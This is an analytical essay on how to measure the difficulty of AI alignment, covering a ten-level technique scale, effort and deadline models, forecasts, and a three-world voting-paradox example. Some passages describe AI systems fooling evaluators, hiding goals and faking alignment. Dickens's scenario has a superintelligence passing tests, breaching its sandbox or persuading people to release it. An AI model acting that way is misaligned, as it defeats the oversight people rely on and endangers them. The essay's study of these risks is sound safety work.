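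The analogy with evolution is open to dispute. Soares acknowledges that people, unlike evolution, can foresee such problems and adjust how they train AI systems. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. The reviewer ends up mostly pessimistic.

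A sharp left turn differs from fast but continuous progress, although Martin notes that the two might look almost the same to the outside world. With continuous progress, each system inside a laboratory could still help to oversee a slightly stronger one, so the methods of levels four to six might keep working. After a sharp left turn, no system close enough in ability would be available to do the overseeing.

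- Level 8 is theoretical research. People work out in advance how AI systems will generalise from their training, because experiments would be useless or too dangerous. This is enough if deep learning follows principles that people can discover without testing the most capable systems.
- Level 9 is a new paradigm. Developers abandon deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which today's leading systems depend. This is enough if no deep-learning system can be aligned but some other kind of system can.
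- Level 10 is impossibility. No technique is enough, because nobody can align a superintelligence even in principle.

Soares thinks that, on a purely technical level, alignment is a normal scientific field to master rather than an extraordinarily hard one. He is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody seems to be working on the central problems.

Some worlds are hard to place on the scale. In a comment, Mateusz Bagiński described one where alignment techniques seem to work well beyond human level, until people gradually realise, around 2100, that their AI systems are not doing what they want. By then it is too late to withdraw them. He would put this world at level eight or higher, although it involves no deliberate deception or sudden leap. Martin replied that it could be level two, since people would have time to notice and could ask fairly obedient superhuman systems for help.

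Martin's answer fits his own definition only if more careful human feedback would have prevented the failure. If preventing it required a theory worked out beforehand, the world belongs at level eight, no matter how slowly the failure happened.

### What the ranking assumes

Martin's scale is ordinal: it puts worlds in order but doesn't measure how far apart they are. He suspects that the jumps from five to six and from seven to eight are especially big. Averaging levels therefore makes no sense. Suppose someone thinks the world is equally likely to be at level two or level eight, with no chance of any other level. The average is five, but the level-five technique would be more than they need at level two and would fail at level eight.

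They can, however, add up credences. The chance that the level-five technique is enough is their total credence in levels one to five, which is 50% here. This assumes nesting, meaning that each technique solves everything the lower ones solve, and more. Martin ordered the techniques with this in mind, though he says he is open to correction.

The question of how sophisticated a method alignment needs can be read in two ways, and nesting also ensures that both give the same answer. The answer could be the most sophisticated method needed for any single failure, found by identifying the lowest-ranked method that prevents each possible failure and taking the highest-ranked of those. It could also be the lowest-ranked single method that prevents every failure.

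Suppose that methods are nested, meaning each one prevents every failure that lower methods prevent, and that the most sophisticated method needed is at level six. That method is then enough by itself. No lower method is enough, because at least one failure needs level six. The least sophisticated method that suffices is therefore also at level six.

The two answers can differ if methods are not nested. In this invented example, a system might fail by pursuing a crude version of the intended goal or by hiding a different goal altogether:

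| Method used alone | Prevents crude goals | Prevents hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human feedback (level 2) | Yes | No |
| Interpretability (level 6) | No | Yes |
| Method derived from theory (level 8) | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback deals with crude goals and interpretability deals with hidden ones, so the most sophisticated method needed is at level six. But the least sophisticated method that suffices on its own is the theoretical one, at level eight. Without it, no single method would suffice, although human feedback and interpretability might suffice together.

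Martin partly avoids this problem by making the levels cumulative. For instance, he expects scalable oversight to use AI systems also trained with RLHF. If the level-six method in the table included human feedback, it would prevent both failures, and both answers would be six again. This approach works only if adding a technique never makes things worse.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks adding human feedback can make things worse. In a comment on *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, he reversed the order of the easiest techniques. He expects Constitutional AI to work only in the easiest worlds, RLHF in slightly harder ones, and plain prompting, without this extra training, in worlds that are harder still, because human feedback directly rewards whatever fools the evaluator. He cites a well-known case in which a simulated robot hand only appeared to be grabbing a ball. The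 system did not need to understand its situation to do this, so he expects this kind of deception to appear early.

Martin agreed in part. He thinks RLHF is worse than prompting if deception arises by default, but better in easy worlds, because the goals it teaches are close enough to the intended ones and the system behaves more reliably. On this view, neither technique always ranks above the other. There could be a world where prompting is enough and RLHF is not, and a developer there who moved up the scale to RLHF to be safe would fail where prompting would have succeeded.

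Nesting may also fail near the top of the scale. One commenter expected any method sound enough for level eight to work on less intelligent systems as well. Martin doubted this and gave the admittedly unrealistic example of a technique for giving a superintelligence all human values, which might not help with a weaker system that could not represent them. People might still need the weaker system, if its job is to do alignment research.

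Wentworth also moved experiments with dangerous systems down to fourth place. If developers can test a system safely, and it doesn't behave better just because it notices the test, they can see whether it misbehaves. Martin replied that level seven means studying misaligned systems to learn general rules, which researchers would then apply to much more powerful systems. The two were ranking different methods under the same name, which is easy to do when the methods are still mostly ideas.

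### Needing several methods at once

Many safety engineers would not expect any single method to be enough. Dung and Mai contrast searching for one extremely dependable technique with defence in depth, which means using several protections so that some can fail without compromising safety. They think no single technique is likely to provide the level of safety needed for catastrophic risks.

How much the extra protections help depends on whether they fail together. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If every technique fails under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%. They also compared seven techniques against seven general conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the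 techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and did not test the techniques on AI systems.

If success requires a combination of methods, the technique threshold is the least sophisticated set that is enough, and sets are harder to rank than single methods. Suppose a developer's current method fails 10% of the time and the developer can add method A or method B. Method A fails 5% of the time, but only when the current method also fails, so the two fail together 5% of the time. Method B fails 20% of the time, independently of the current method, so the two fail together 2% of the time, which makes B the better addition even though it is less reliable on its own.

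Some combinations of methods may not be possible. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, AI feedback and interpretability fit together easily, because current models learn most of their abilities before developers apply these techniques. Debate and iterated distillation and amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, so a developer may not be able to add them to an existing system. Martin's scale can describe worlds that need a combination only if each level stands for a set of methods that work together.

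### The 2024 revision

Another commenter, Joseph Bloom, questioned whether it makes sense to describe the world by the tools that would work in it. He compared the scale to a ranking of diseases by how hard they are to cure, made before anyone understood them. Martin accepted that the scale was unscientific and said he had written it mainly for people in governance and strategy, who might use it like a poster in a military triage tent. But he thought it could correspond to something real, such as how much pressure beyond ordinary feedback it takes to make a system behave.

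*How difficult is AI Alignment?* develops this idea by making difficulty depend on the architecture of the AI system, the High Impact Tasks that aligned systems must perform, and the complexity of the feedback developers need to give. Once someone has specified all three, there is a definite answer to whether the system will do the tasks as intended, even if nobody knows it yet.

The same technique may work on one architecture and fail on another. Constitutional AI might be enough for a plain language model but not for an equally capable system trained throughout by reinforcement learning to achieve a single goal. Systems made of several connected language models may also be easier to align than one large model, because people can see more of how the system reaches a decision. The level therefore depends partly on what developers choose to build. Level nine replaces deep learning, which is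 a change of architecture, so it fits poorly on a list of techniques for a given kind of system.

The High Impact Tasks are jobs that would substantially reduce the overall risk from AI. Some are fairly limited, such as quickly and cheaply protecting a computer system against any attacker. Others are far more demanding, such as running a large part of the economy and the military without human help.

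Feedback covers everything developers use to shape the system. It includes human ratings at levels two and three, realistic simulations or superhuman AI judgements at levels four and five, and information about the system's internal workings from level six onward. In the article's terms, alignment is relatively easy if much harder tasks need only slightly more complex feedback, and hard if each harder task needs disproportionately more complex feedback.

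Some of these tasks are themselves alignment research, which makes it harder to assign a level. In a comment on the article, Martin imagines a system aligned by scalable oversight, at level four, that fully automates the interpretability research needed for level six. A second system, aligned using that research, then greatly reduces the risk from other AI. He says the difficulty here is four, because people only had to align the first system themselves. By that rule, many worlds at level five would also drop to level four, since level five already means using systems aligned by earlier techniques to do research. The rule is sensible if the scale measures what people must achieve without AI help, but the original list does not apply it consistently.

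### One dimension or two?

The revision puts the difficulty of the tasks and the complexity of the feedback on one scale. McAleese's *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* had proposed keeping two similar quantities separate. Its chart of automated alignment researchers had one dimension for how capable an AI must be to do useful alignment research and another for how hard that AI would be to align compared with a full AGI or a superintelligence.

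Martin commented that the chart was a useful addition to his scale, and "better on reflection" than a single line. He had combined the two dimensions because he thought many people treated them as one, but he accepted that two would correspond better to real things. In the same discussion, McAleese suggested plotting alignment difficulty against capability and looking at the slope. The steeper the slope, the more new alignment problems appear as systems become more capable. Martin's scale then shows the difficulty at one point on the line, the level of capability that people need.

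The 2024 article rejects the proposal, arguing that people's views on the two dimensions go together. Those who think a task needs very complex feedback also tend to think that only very powerful AI, such as AI that can build self-replicating nanotechnology, can reduce the risk enough. Those who expect simpler feedback to be enough usually have more modest tasks in mind. The article's explanation is that anyone who considers alignment hard will worry more about other developers' misaligned systems and want a more powerful AI to deal with them.

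That explanation may well be correct about people's opinions, but it is a weak reason to combine the dimensions. Suppose Ana and Ben both say alignment is at level six. Ana thinks better cyberdefence would be enough, and that aligning an AI able to provide it takes a level-six technique. Ben thinks a level-four technique would do for cyberdefence, but that people need far more powerful AI, which requires level six. If they both learn that cyberdefence will not be enough, Ana should move to a higher level and Ben should stay at six, a difference that their shared rating doesn't show.

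A commenter on the article also suspected that the difficulty of the tasks depends more on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in fields such as cybersecurity. Martin agreed, calling this "maybe the most important" factor, and added that the article held everything except alignment fixed. But if the balance between attack and defence can change the tasks while the slope stays the same, the two dimensions can vary separately, and his earlier comment was right. It is safer to state a level with the capability it applies to, as in "level six for AI that can automate cyberdefence".

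### Where current practice sits

In 2023 Martin placed the techniques that developers used on their leading models between levels two and three, and said there was substantial research on levels four to six. He guessed that GPT-4, then the leading model, needed about the level of technique that developers were already using, and that its successor might need level five. The 2024 article still described current systems as aligned by techniques from the lowest levels.

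More recent documents suggest that training still centres on levels two and three. In 2025 Dung and Mai described RLHF as a default part of many developers' training, partly because its cost is moderate and it also makes models more useful. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, to behave in line with the values in a written constitution. It also reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, was its first to criticise the constitution's rule that it must obey certain hard constraints even when it considers them unethical.

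Placing current practice at around level three is approximate. Martin defines that level by feedback from an AI model, and Anthropic's written constitution does not by itself place its training at exactly that level, because a company could also use a constitution to guide human raters or write training examples. The evidence for the constitution comes from one company.

Developers also study their models' alignment before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a comprehensive alignment assessment as well as tests of safeguards and honesty. Such an assessment can reveal that a technique has failed, but it moves the training to a higher level only if developers use the findings to change the model.

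Level five has changed most since 2023, when it was described as a hope for the future. In a 2026 study, Anthropic had AI agents research training methods that reduce common alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' methods improved scores on safety benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the trained model remained safer in an audit that used conversations of several turns.

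The AI agents were assisting with alignment research, but on a task where people already had benchmarks to measure success. They were improving the kind of training used at the lower levels, and the benchmarks and the audit both measured behaviour. Level five requires AI systems to help invent oversight that catches what human evaluators miss, and a higher benchmark score cannot show that they have done so.

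## How likely is success before dangerous systems arrive?

People align AI by the deadline only if three things happen first. Researchers must put in the required effort, the research must have the serial time it needs, and developers must adopt the result. *Uptake* is the chance that developers recognise a sufficient method once it exists and apply it properly in time. The measure is then:

chance of success by the deadline = chance that researchers finish in time × uptake

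If researchers have a 40% chance of finishing before the deadline and a 70% chance of uptake if they do (both numbers are invented), the chance of success is 28%. Even if they were certain to finish, it would be only 70%. Uptake also depends on when they finish, because companies need time to test a method and governments need time to require it. Three years might be enough for both, but a method finished three weeks before the deadline may come too late to be adopted.

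### The problem and people's conduct

The chance of success has five inputs, and only some of them describe the problem:

- Required effort and serial time concern the problem, although people can choose an easier target.
- The pace of work concerns conduct. It depends on how many people work on alignment, how well they work, and how much computing and AI help they get.
- The deadline mostly concerns conduct. How hard it is to build dangerous AI is a fact about technology, but companies choose how much to spend on building it, and governments choose whether to slow them down.
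- Uptake concerns conduct too, although a cheap method is easier to adopt than an expensive one, and the cost of the method is part of the problem.

Serial time can be a tighter limit than it looks, because some of the research may require systems that don't exist yet. A comment on *AI risk microdynamics survey* argues that people are unlikely to solve alignment independently of AGI, since experimenting on AI systems speeds up the work dramatically. For example, the research might take six years in sequence, with the last two requiring systems close to AGI. If those systems appear only one year before the deadline, researchers will fail however early they started.

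In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger similarly warns that an automated researcher handed the hard parts of alignment could take a while to solve them, and that a developer in a race might not have that long. Two of the research areas he recommends would help with this. Researchers can build "model organisms", models they deliberately make misaligned, to start studying a problem before it arises by itself. They can also work on "control", which means making it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage their research, so that they can use imperfect AI assistants for longer.

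AI help may speed up alignment research but also bring the deadline closer. Suppose AI doubles the speed of all research, so that a deadline ten years away is now five years away. Alignment researchers still get the same amount of work done before it arrives. But a two-year trial still takes two years and a law still takes as long to pass, so the change lowers the chance of success even though the amount of research is the same.

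A method that removes a risk may go unused if leading AI researchers doubt that the risk is real. *Amplify Rohin's prediction on AGI researchers*, the announcement of a forecasting competition, suggests that a company will pay for a safer technique only if its decision-makers think it is necessary, and that senior AI researchers influence those decision-makers. Governments will probably defer to prestigious AI experts as well.

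### What Yudkowsky means by "difficult"

Yudkowsky's pessimism is about the chance of success. In 2022 he explained that by calling alignment difficult he meant that, in practice and with existing techniques, avoiding near-certain extinction is "an overly large ask that we are not on course to get". Whether we are on course depends on how fast people are working and how long they have, as well as on the problem itself.

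He isn't setting a technique threshold when he refers to existing techniques, because he has no ranking in mind and says he would accept any method that worked. He also isn't estimating required effort. He thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. The six months would be spent applying those ideas and don't include the work needed to write the textbook.

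Yudkowsky sets an unusually loose target. He would accept an AGI that could carry out one extremely powerful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith rejects such a minimal definition because he wants to cover more of the problem than safe access to one capability that people could then use to make the world safer. Yudkowsky thinks the choice of target matters little, because nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk below near-certainty, and people who managed that could probably get it below 5% with only slightly more effort. Someone who thought this further reduction was harder could agree with him about the loose target and be much more pessimistic about a strict one.

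Yudkowsky also separates having limited time from having only one try, and thinks either alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. The time limit comes from competition. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. His conclusion therefore relies on a forecast of what people will do, and someone could accept all his technical claims but expect governments to impose such a halt.

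"Not on course" also has no number attached. It would fit a 2% chance of success, and arguably a 30% chance.

### A projection for the next five years

*How hard a problem is alignment?* uses numbers to estimate whether alignment is on course. Its author guesses that alignment is about 10% done, hopes that AGI is at least five years away, and would like the work to be finished by then. The number of safety researchers has been growing by roughly 20% a year. After five more years at that rate, the field would be about 2.5 times as large (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). Under steady growth, the total work done increases by the same factor as the size of the field, so alignment would be about 25% done.

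In the essay's next scenario, growth rises immediately to 50% a year. After five years the field would be 7.6 times as large, but the total work done would be only about four times today's total, because most of the new researchers would arrive towards the end. Alignment would then be about 40% done.

A field that has done 10,000 person-years of work in total and has always grown by 20% a year is now adding about 1,800 a year. Over the next five years it would add about 15,000 if growth stayed at 20%, and about 30,000 if growth rose to 50%. Over two years it would add about 4,400 at the lower rate and 5,600 at the higher one. Faster recruitment would therefore help a lot if the deadline is five or more years away, but much less if it is two.

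The author thinks 50% growth is achievable. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had 460 applicants for summer 2023 and more than 1,220 a year later. The author names funding as the main limit. But applicants are not yet researchers, and experienced people have to take time from their own work to train them. The author accepts that this might mean somewhat less research at first, but the four-fold figure doesn't account for that loss.

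A more hopeful version of the projection assumes that alignment is 20% done, not counting routine work. The same growth rates would then bring it to 50% or 80% in five years. This version depends on AI systems doing much of the routine work under close supervision, and the author is unwilling to let them do the rest unsupervised.

If researchers complete 40% of the expected work by the deadline, their chance of success is not necessarily 40%, because it depends on how uncertain the required effort is. They can succeed only if the problem turns out to be easier than expected. If alignment certainly needed 100,000 person-years, for example, completing 40,000 by the deadline would mean certain failure.

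The log-uniform model from the discussion of required effort can show this. Suppose researchers have done 10,000 person-years, and the required effort is somewhere between 20,000 and 500,000, with every factor of two equally likely. The middle of this range, on a logarithmic scale, is 100,000, which matches the guess that alignment is 10% done. The chance that the work is finished is then:

- at 25,000 person-years, ln(25,000/20,000) / ln(500,000/20,000), or about 7%
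- at 40,000 person-years, ln(40,000/20,000) / ln(500,000/20,000), or about 22%

Here, "25% done" corresponds to a 7% chance of success and "40% done" to a 22% chance. If uptake is 50%, these fall to about 3% and 11%. The range is invented, and its width strongly affects the results. When the expected total is out of reach, a wider range gives a higher chance of success. With the same midpoint, a range from 10,000 to a million would give chances of 20% and 30% before accounting for uptake, while a range from 50,000 to 200,000 would make both zero.

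Uncertainty about the deadline can also raise the estimated chance of success. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be two, five or fifteen years away, and the field keeps growing by 20% a year. Using the range from 20,000 to 500,000 again, the chance that researchers finish in time is zero, 7% and 63% respectively. The average is 23%, and almost all of it comes from the fifteen-year case. Using only the five-year deadline would give 7%.

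### Would developers succeed in a steam-engine world?

Hubinger expects developers to succeed in a steam-engine world, where bad behaviour is easy to detect. Michael Dickens, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, thinks developers will probably fail unless they and governments take the risk of extinction more seriously.

Dickens describes a scenario in which a leading developer has an AI almost powerful enough to kill everyone. The developer learns to detect when this system is only pretending to be aligned, and fixes it. Satisfied, the developer scales up to superintelligence, where the same techniques fail. Small changes would fix them, but the new system is clever enough to pass the tests that caught the old one, so the developer never gets the chance to make those changes. The system may find a weakness in its isolated test environment, persuade someone to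 let it out, or keep pretending until the developer releases it.

Alignment can fail this way even if it needs little work, but not in the world Hubinger described. Faults in that world are easy to detect, and the faulty system in this story passes every test. The story contradicts Hubinger only if "steam engine" refers to the amount of work, which is how one of Dickens's commenters read Olah's chart.

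Dickens's own numbers suggest that the two are not far apart. If alignment is easy and the methods also carry over to superintelligence, he thinks people will probably be all right, and his offhand guess is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment. That case is close to Hubinger's. Dickens expects failure mainly because he thinks the methods probably won't carry over, since nobody can predict how a system that can out-think them will think.

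A commenter objected to this inference. A new catastrophic problem could appear at any point as AI improves, but that doesn't make one likely at each new step, especially if the last few steps brought none. A simple rule that treats all the steps as alike gives a 10% chance of failure after eight successes in a row. Dickens would presumably deny that they are alike, because the step to superintelligence is the first where the system can outwit its testers. That is a good reason to distrust the 10%, but it doesn't show that the true figure is above 50%. Another commenter said that most people working on alignment, himself included, consider the risk unacceptably high, but that an unacceptable risk can still be well below 50%.

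Aligned AI might also help solve the remaining alignment problems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* includes a hopeful story in which people create a robustly aligned replacement for human researchers, which then finishes the work. Dickens accepts that he would worry less about such a plan if alignment were easy, but he would still worry that nobody has tried the method before, that failure would be fatal, and that people find it harder to judge the work as they hand over more of it. The plan also takes time, and the developer has to be willing to wait for the AI to finish.

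Dickens's other argument is that a developer might be unwilling to do the work, because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power. This could happen in Hubinger's world, since an easily detected fault still does harm if nobody stops to fix it. Dickens thinks a sufficiently careful developer could reduce this danger by building advanced AI first, but that no frontier company has credibly shown it would do the right thing.

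The chance of failure under this argument depends on how many developers have to behave well. If five companies each independently have a 13% chance of rushing, the chance that at least one rushes is about 50%. If they all respond to the same pressures and either all rush or all wait, it stays at 13%. A single reckless company may also do less damage if others already have aligned systems that can contain it. Dickens is right that easy alignment does not guarantee success, but he doesn't establish that failure is likely. Hubinger adapted his essay from a document for colleagues at Anthropic and gives no reason to expect every other developer to meet the challenge too, so his confidence is more convincing for one careful company than for the whole industry.

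### When is the deadline?

Forecast dates for advanced AI moved much closer during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

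The change in November was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down substantially. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

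They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they think any errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

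Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return that year, but considers it a realistic possibility. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

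Other forecasts are later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. In October 2025 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in June 2033, with the middle half of their forecast running from October 2028 to June 2045. By July 2026 their central date was only eight months earlier, in October 2032.

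The latest date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters who answered in April and May 2026. Their median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored. The article says they defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so its readers may not agree in a year's time whether it was right.

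None of these milestones exactly matches the deadline. An AI could be so good at cyberattacks and AI research that it was too dangerous to lose control of, well before it met LEAP's definition of AGI. A superhuman AI researcher might need time to produce something that people could not stop. Metaculus forecasters put the gap between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence at about 33 months, but the middle half of their forecast ranged from 9 months to more than 11 years.

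Disagreement about when dangerous systems will arrive affects the chance of success more than most other disagreements do. In the example above, a deadline in late 2027 would arrive after about 12,000 person-years of alignment work, which is less than the lowest required effort the example allows. If the deadline were 2050 and the field kept growing by 20% a year, the total would pass 600,000 person-years, which is more than the highest. Changing the deadline therefore moves the chance of success from zero to 100%, even though the problem is equally hard in both cases. Real estimates should leave some probability outside the example's range of required effort, but two people who agree about required effort can still disagree almost this much about the chance of success.

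*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some evidence about whose dates to trust by comparing forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. These results are a reason to give LEAP's 2050 less weight, but a weaker reason to accept 2027, because a forecaster can be right about the next 18 months of progress and still be wrong about when AI becomes impossible to stop.

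### What forecasters count as solving alignment

Several forecasting questions are directly about alignment, and the answers range from 1% to 35%. Much of the difference comes from how the questions define success.

The lowest figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, where 212 forecasters estimated the chance that people will know how to keep control of highly capable AI before weak AGI is created. Their median answer was 1%, and the mean was 4.5%, which suggests that a few of them were much more hopeful. But if superintelligence comes almost three years after weak AGI, as Metaculus users expected, people could still solve the problem between weak AGI and the deadline.

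Other questions depend on what a company announces. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* stood at 1% in June 2026, with a deadline at the end of June 2027. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* stood at 21% in September 2025. OpenAI has until 2030 to say that a superintelligence built today, with its current methods alone, would be safe and aligned. The later deadline probably explains some of the gap, and the Manifold market was very small. Both questions would count a sincere but mistaken announcement as a success, but not a solution that OpenAI kept secret or that another company found.

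*Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* was a prediction market about an OpenAI team that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of alignment by July 2027. It would resolve Yes if Yudkowsky, a well-known critic, rather than the company, judged that the team had succeeded. It resolved No, but the rules also allowed a No if the team dissolved or changed direction before convincing him, so the result may reflect the organisation of one company more than the difficulty of the problem.

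A larger group of judges makes the answer depend less on one person. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks what share of experts will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. The forecast was about 31% in July 2025, rose to 41% by September and had fallen to 20% by June 2026. Only a few dozen people took part, so some of this movement may be noise. The figure is also a share of experts, not a probability that alignment is solved. Even if forecasters were quite sure that 20% of experts will be satisfied, most people would not call the problem solved while the rest were not. The survey year, 2029, could also fall after the deadline on the shortest forecasts and two decades before it on the longest.

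The 35% comes from *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a Manifold market that resolves one year after AGI arrives. It resolves yes if leading researchers and AI systems say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. Its creator intends to decide mainly by asking three leading AIs. Agreement on a plan would not mean that developers had applied a solution, and misaligned AIs that were good at hiding it could also say the plan was fine.

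Another Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, comes closer to separating how hard alignment is from how people handle it. Traders bet on what the reason for an okay outcome would be. In February 2026 they gave 19% to the possibility that something like training on human data followed by RLHF "just works", and 18% to AI advancing slowly and gradually enough for people to find and fix each problem safely. In March they gave only 5% to humanity delaying AI and making a tremendous effort to solve alignment first. Traders therefore seem to think an okay outcome is more likely to come from an easy problem or gradual progress than from exceptional effort. But these percentages assume an okay outcome, so they don't show how likely traders think one is.

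## When do the three measures disagree about which world is harder?

The three measures rank worlds in the same order if worlds at a higher level always need more work than worlds at a lower one, and if the pace of work, the deadline, serial time and uptake are the same in every world. Researchers then finish later in the worlds that need more work, so they have less chance of beating the deadline.

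In an invented example, researchers do 2,000 person-years of alignment work a year, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 20 years. Uptake is 0.5, and serial time is too short to matter. World A is at level two and needs 10,000 person-years, World B is at level four and needs 20,000, and World C is at level eight and needs 30,000. Researchers would finish in 5, 10 and 15 years respectively, so their chances of beating the deadline are 75%, 50% and 25%. Multiplying by uptake gives chances of success of 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%. By all three measures, A is the easiest world and C the hardest.

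The finishing time is the required effort divided by the yearly pace, or the serial time if that is longer. If the serial time were 16 years in all three worlds, researchers in each would finish in year 16 and have a 10% chance of success. No two measures would rank the worlds in opposite orders, but the chance of success would no longer show which world is harder.

These conditions are stricter than they need to be. If uptake were lower in B than in A, for example, the order would stay the same. It reverses only if some other difference sufficiently favours the world that needs more work. Here, B would need more than 1.5 times A's uptake, because researchers in A are 1.5 times as likely to finish in time. If researchers have no chance of finishing, even perfect uptake doesn't help. Dickens similarly writes in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that if alignment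 is hard, people die even if a safety-conscious developer is the first to build superintelligence.

### Changing one condition at a time

The pace of work may differ between worlds because people react to what they see. If failures in World B alarmed people into doing 5,000 person-years of work a year, they would finish in four years, one year sooner than in World A. The chance of success by the deadline would then be higher in B (40%) than in A (37.5%), even though B needs twice as much work.

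People's reactions can also move the deadline. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* suggests that if alignment is very hard, tests on leading systems could show this and motivate people to stop progress towards transformative AI. People in World B might slow progress rather than stop it. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 years in World A, where nobody sees a reason to slow down, and at any time in the next 30 years in World B. If researchers worked at their original pace, they would have a 50% chance of finishing in time in A and a 67% chance in B.

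In another case, the pace and the deadline are again the same in all three worlds, but World C needs only 4,000 person-years because the theory turns out to be short once somebody finds the right approach. Researchers there finish after two years, and the chance of success is 45%. Required effort and the chance of success both rank the worlds C, A, B from easiest to hardest, while the technique threshold still ranks them A, B, C.

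The theory can take this little effort to develop only in World C. If people in World A could also develop a level-eight method with 4,000 person-years of work, they would do that instead of putting 10,000 into human feedback, provided that higher methods also work in easier worlds. World A would then need at most 4,000 person-years, and C could not be easier than A by effort. The example therefore works only if the same method takes different amounts of effort in different worlds. This is a reasonable assumption, since the worlds differ in how AI systems learn. Perhaps neural networks in World C follow a few simple laws, while those in World A are messy inside but respond well to feedback.

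Next, suppose that the theory in World C consists of eight discoveries that people must make in order, each taking two years. The field could supply the labour in two years, but the research still takes 16. The chance of success in C falls to 10%, and the order becomes A, B, C. The technique threshold gives the same order, but only by coincidence, because the calculation doesn't use the level of the method.

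Finally, let uptake be 0.2 in World A and 0.9 in the other two. Uptake could be low in an easy world because nobody takes the problem seriously. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* lists reckless actors, misuse and institutional mistakes on technically easy problems as the main concerns at the easy end of its scale. Dickens's developer who knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work for fear of a competitor would fit in World A.

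### An example with no overall ranking

With those three changes, the worlds look like this:

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required effort (person-years) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Technique threshold | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
| Serial time | Too short to matter | Too short to matter | 16 years |
| Research finishes after | 5 years | 10 years | 16 years |
| Chance of finishing in time | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
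| Uptake | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Each measure now gives a different order:

| Measure | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required effort | C | A | B |
| Technique threshold | A | B | C |
| Chance of success | B | C | A |

A majority vote, with one vote for each measure, gives no overall ranking of these three worlds. World A is easier than World B by effort and method, World B is easier than World C by method and chance of success, and World C is easier than World A by effort and chance of success. Each world therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, always by two votes to one. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

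Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie, since each world comes first once, second once and third once. Averaging the underlying figures would require choosing how many person-years count as much as one level or one percentage point of success, and levels have no fixed size. Giving one measure more than half the votes would produce a ranking, but the other two measures would have no effect on it.

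The circle depends on the exact numbers. If uptake in World A were 0.25 instead of 0.2, its chance of success would be about 19%, just above World C's, and a majority would rank the worlds A, B, C. The same happens if the deadline is spread over 19 years instead of 20. The disagreement about World B is much less sensitive to the numbers, because in both cases B is still the hardest by effort and the most likely to succeed.

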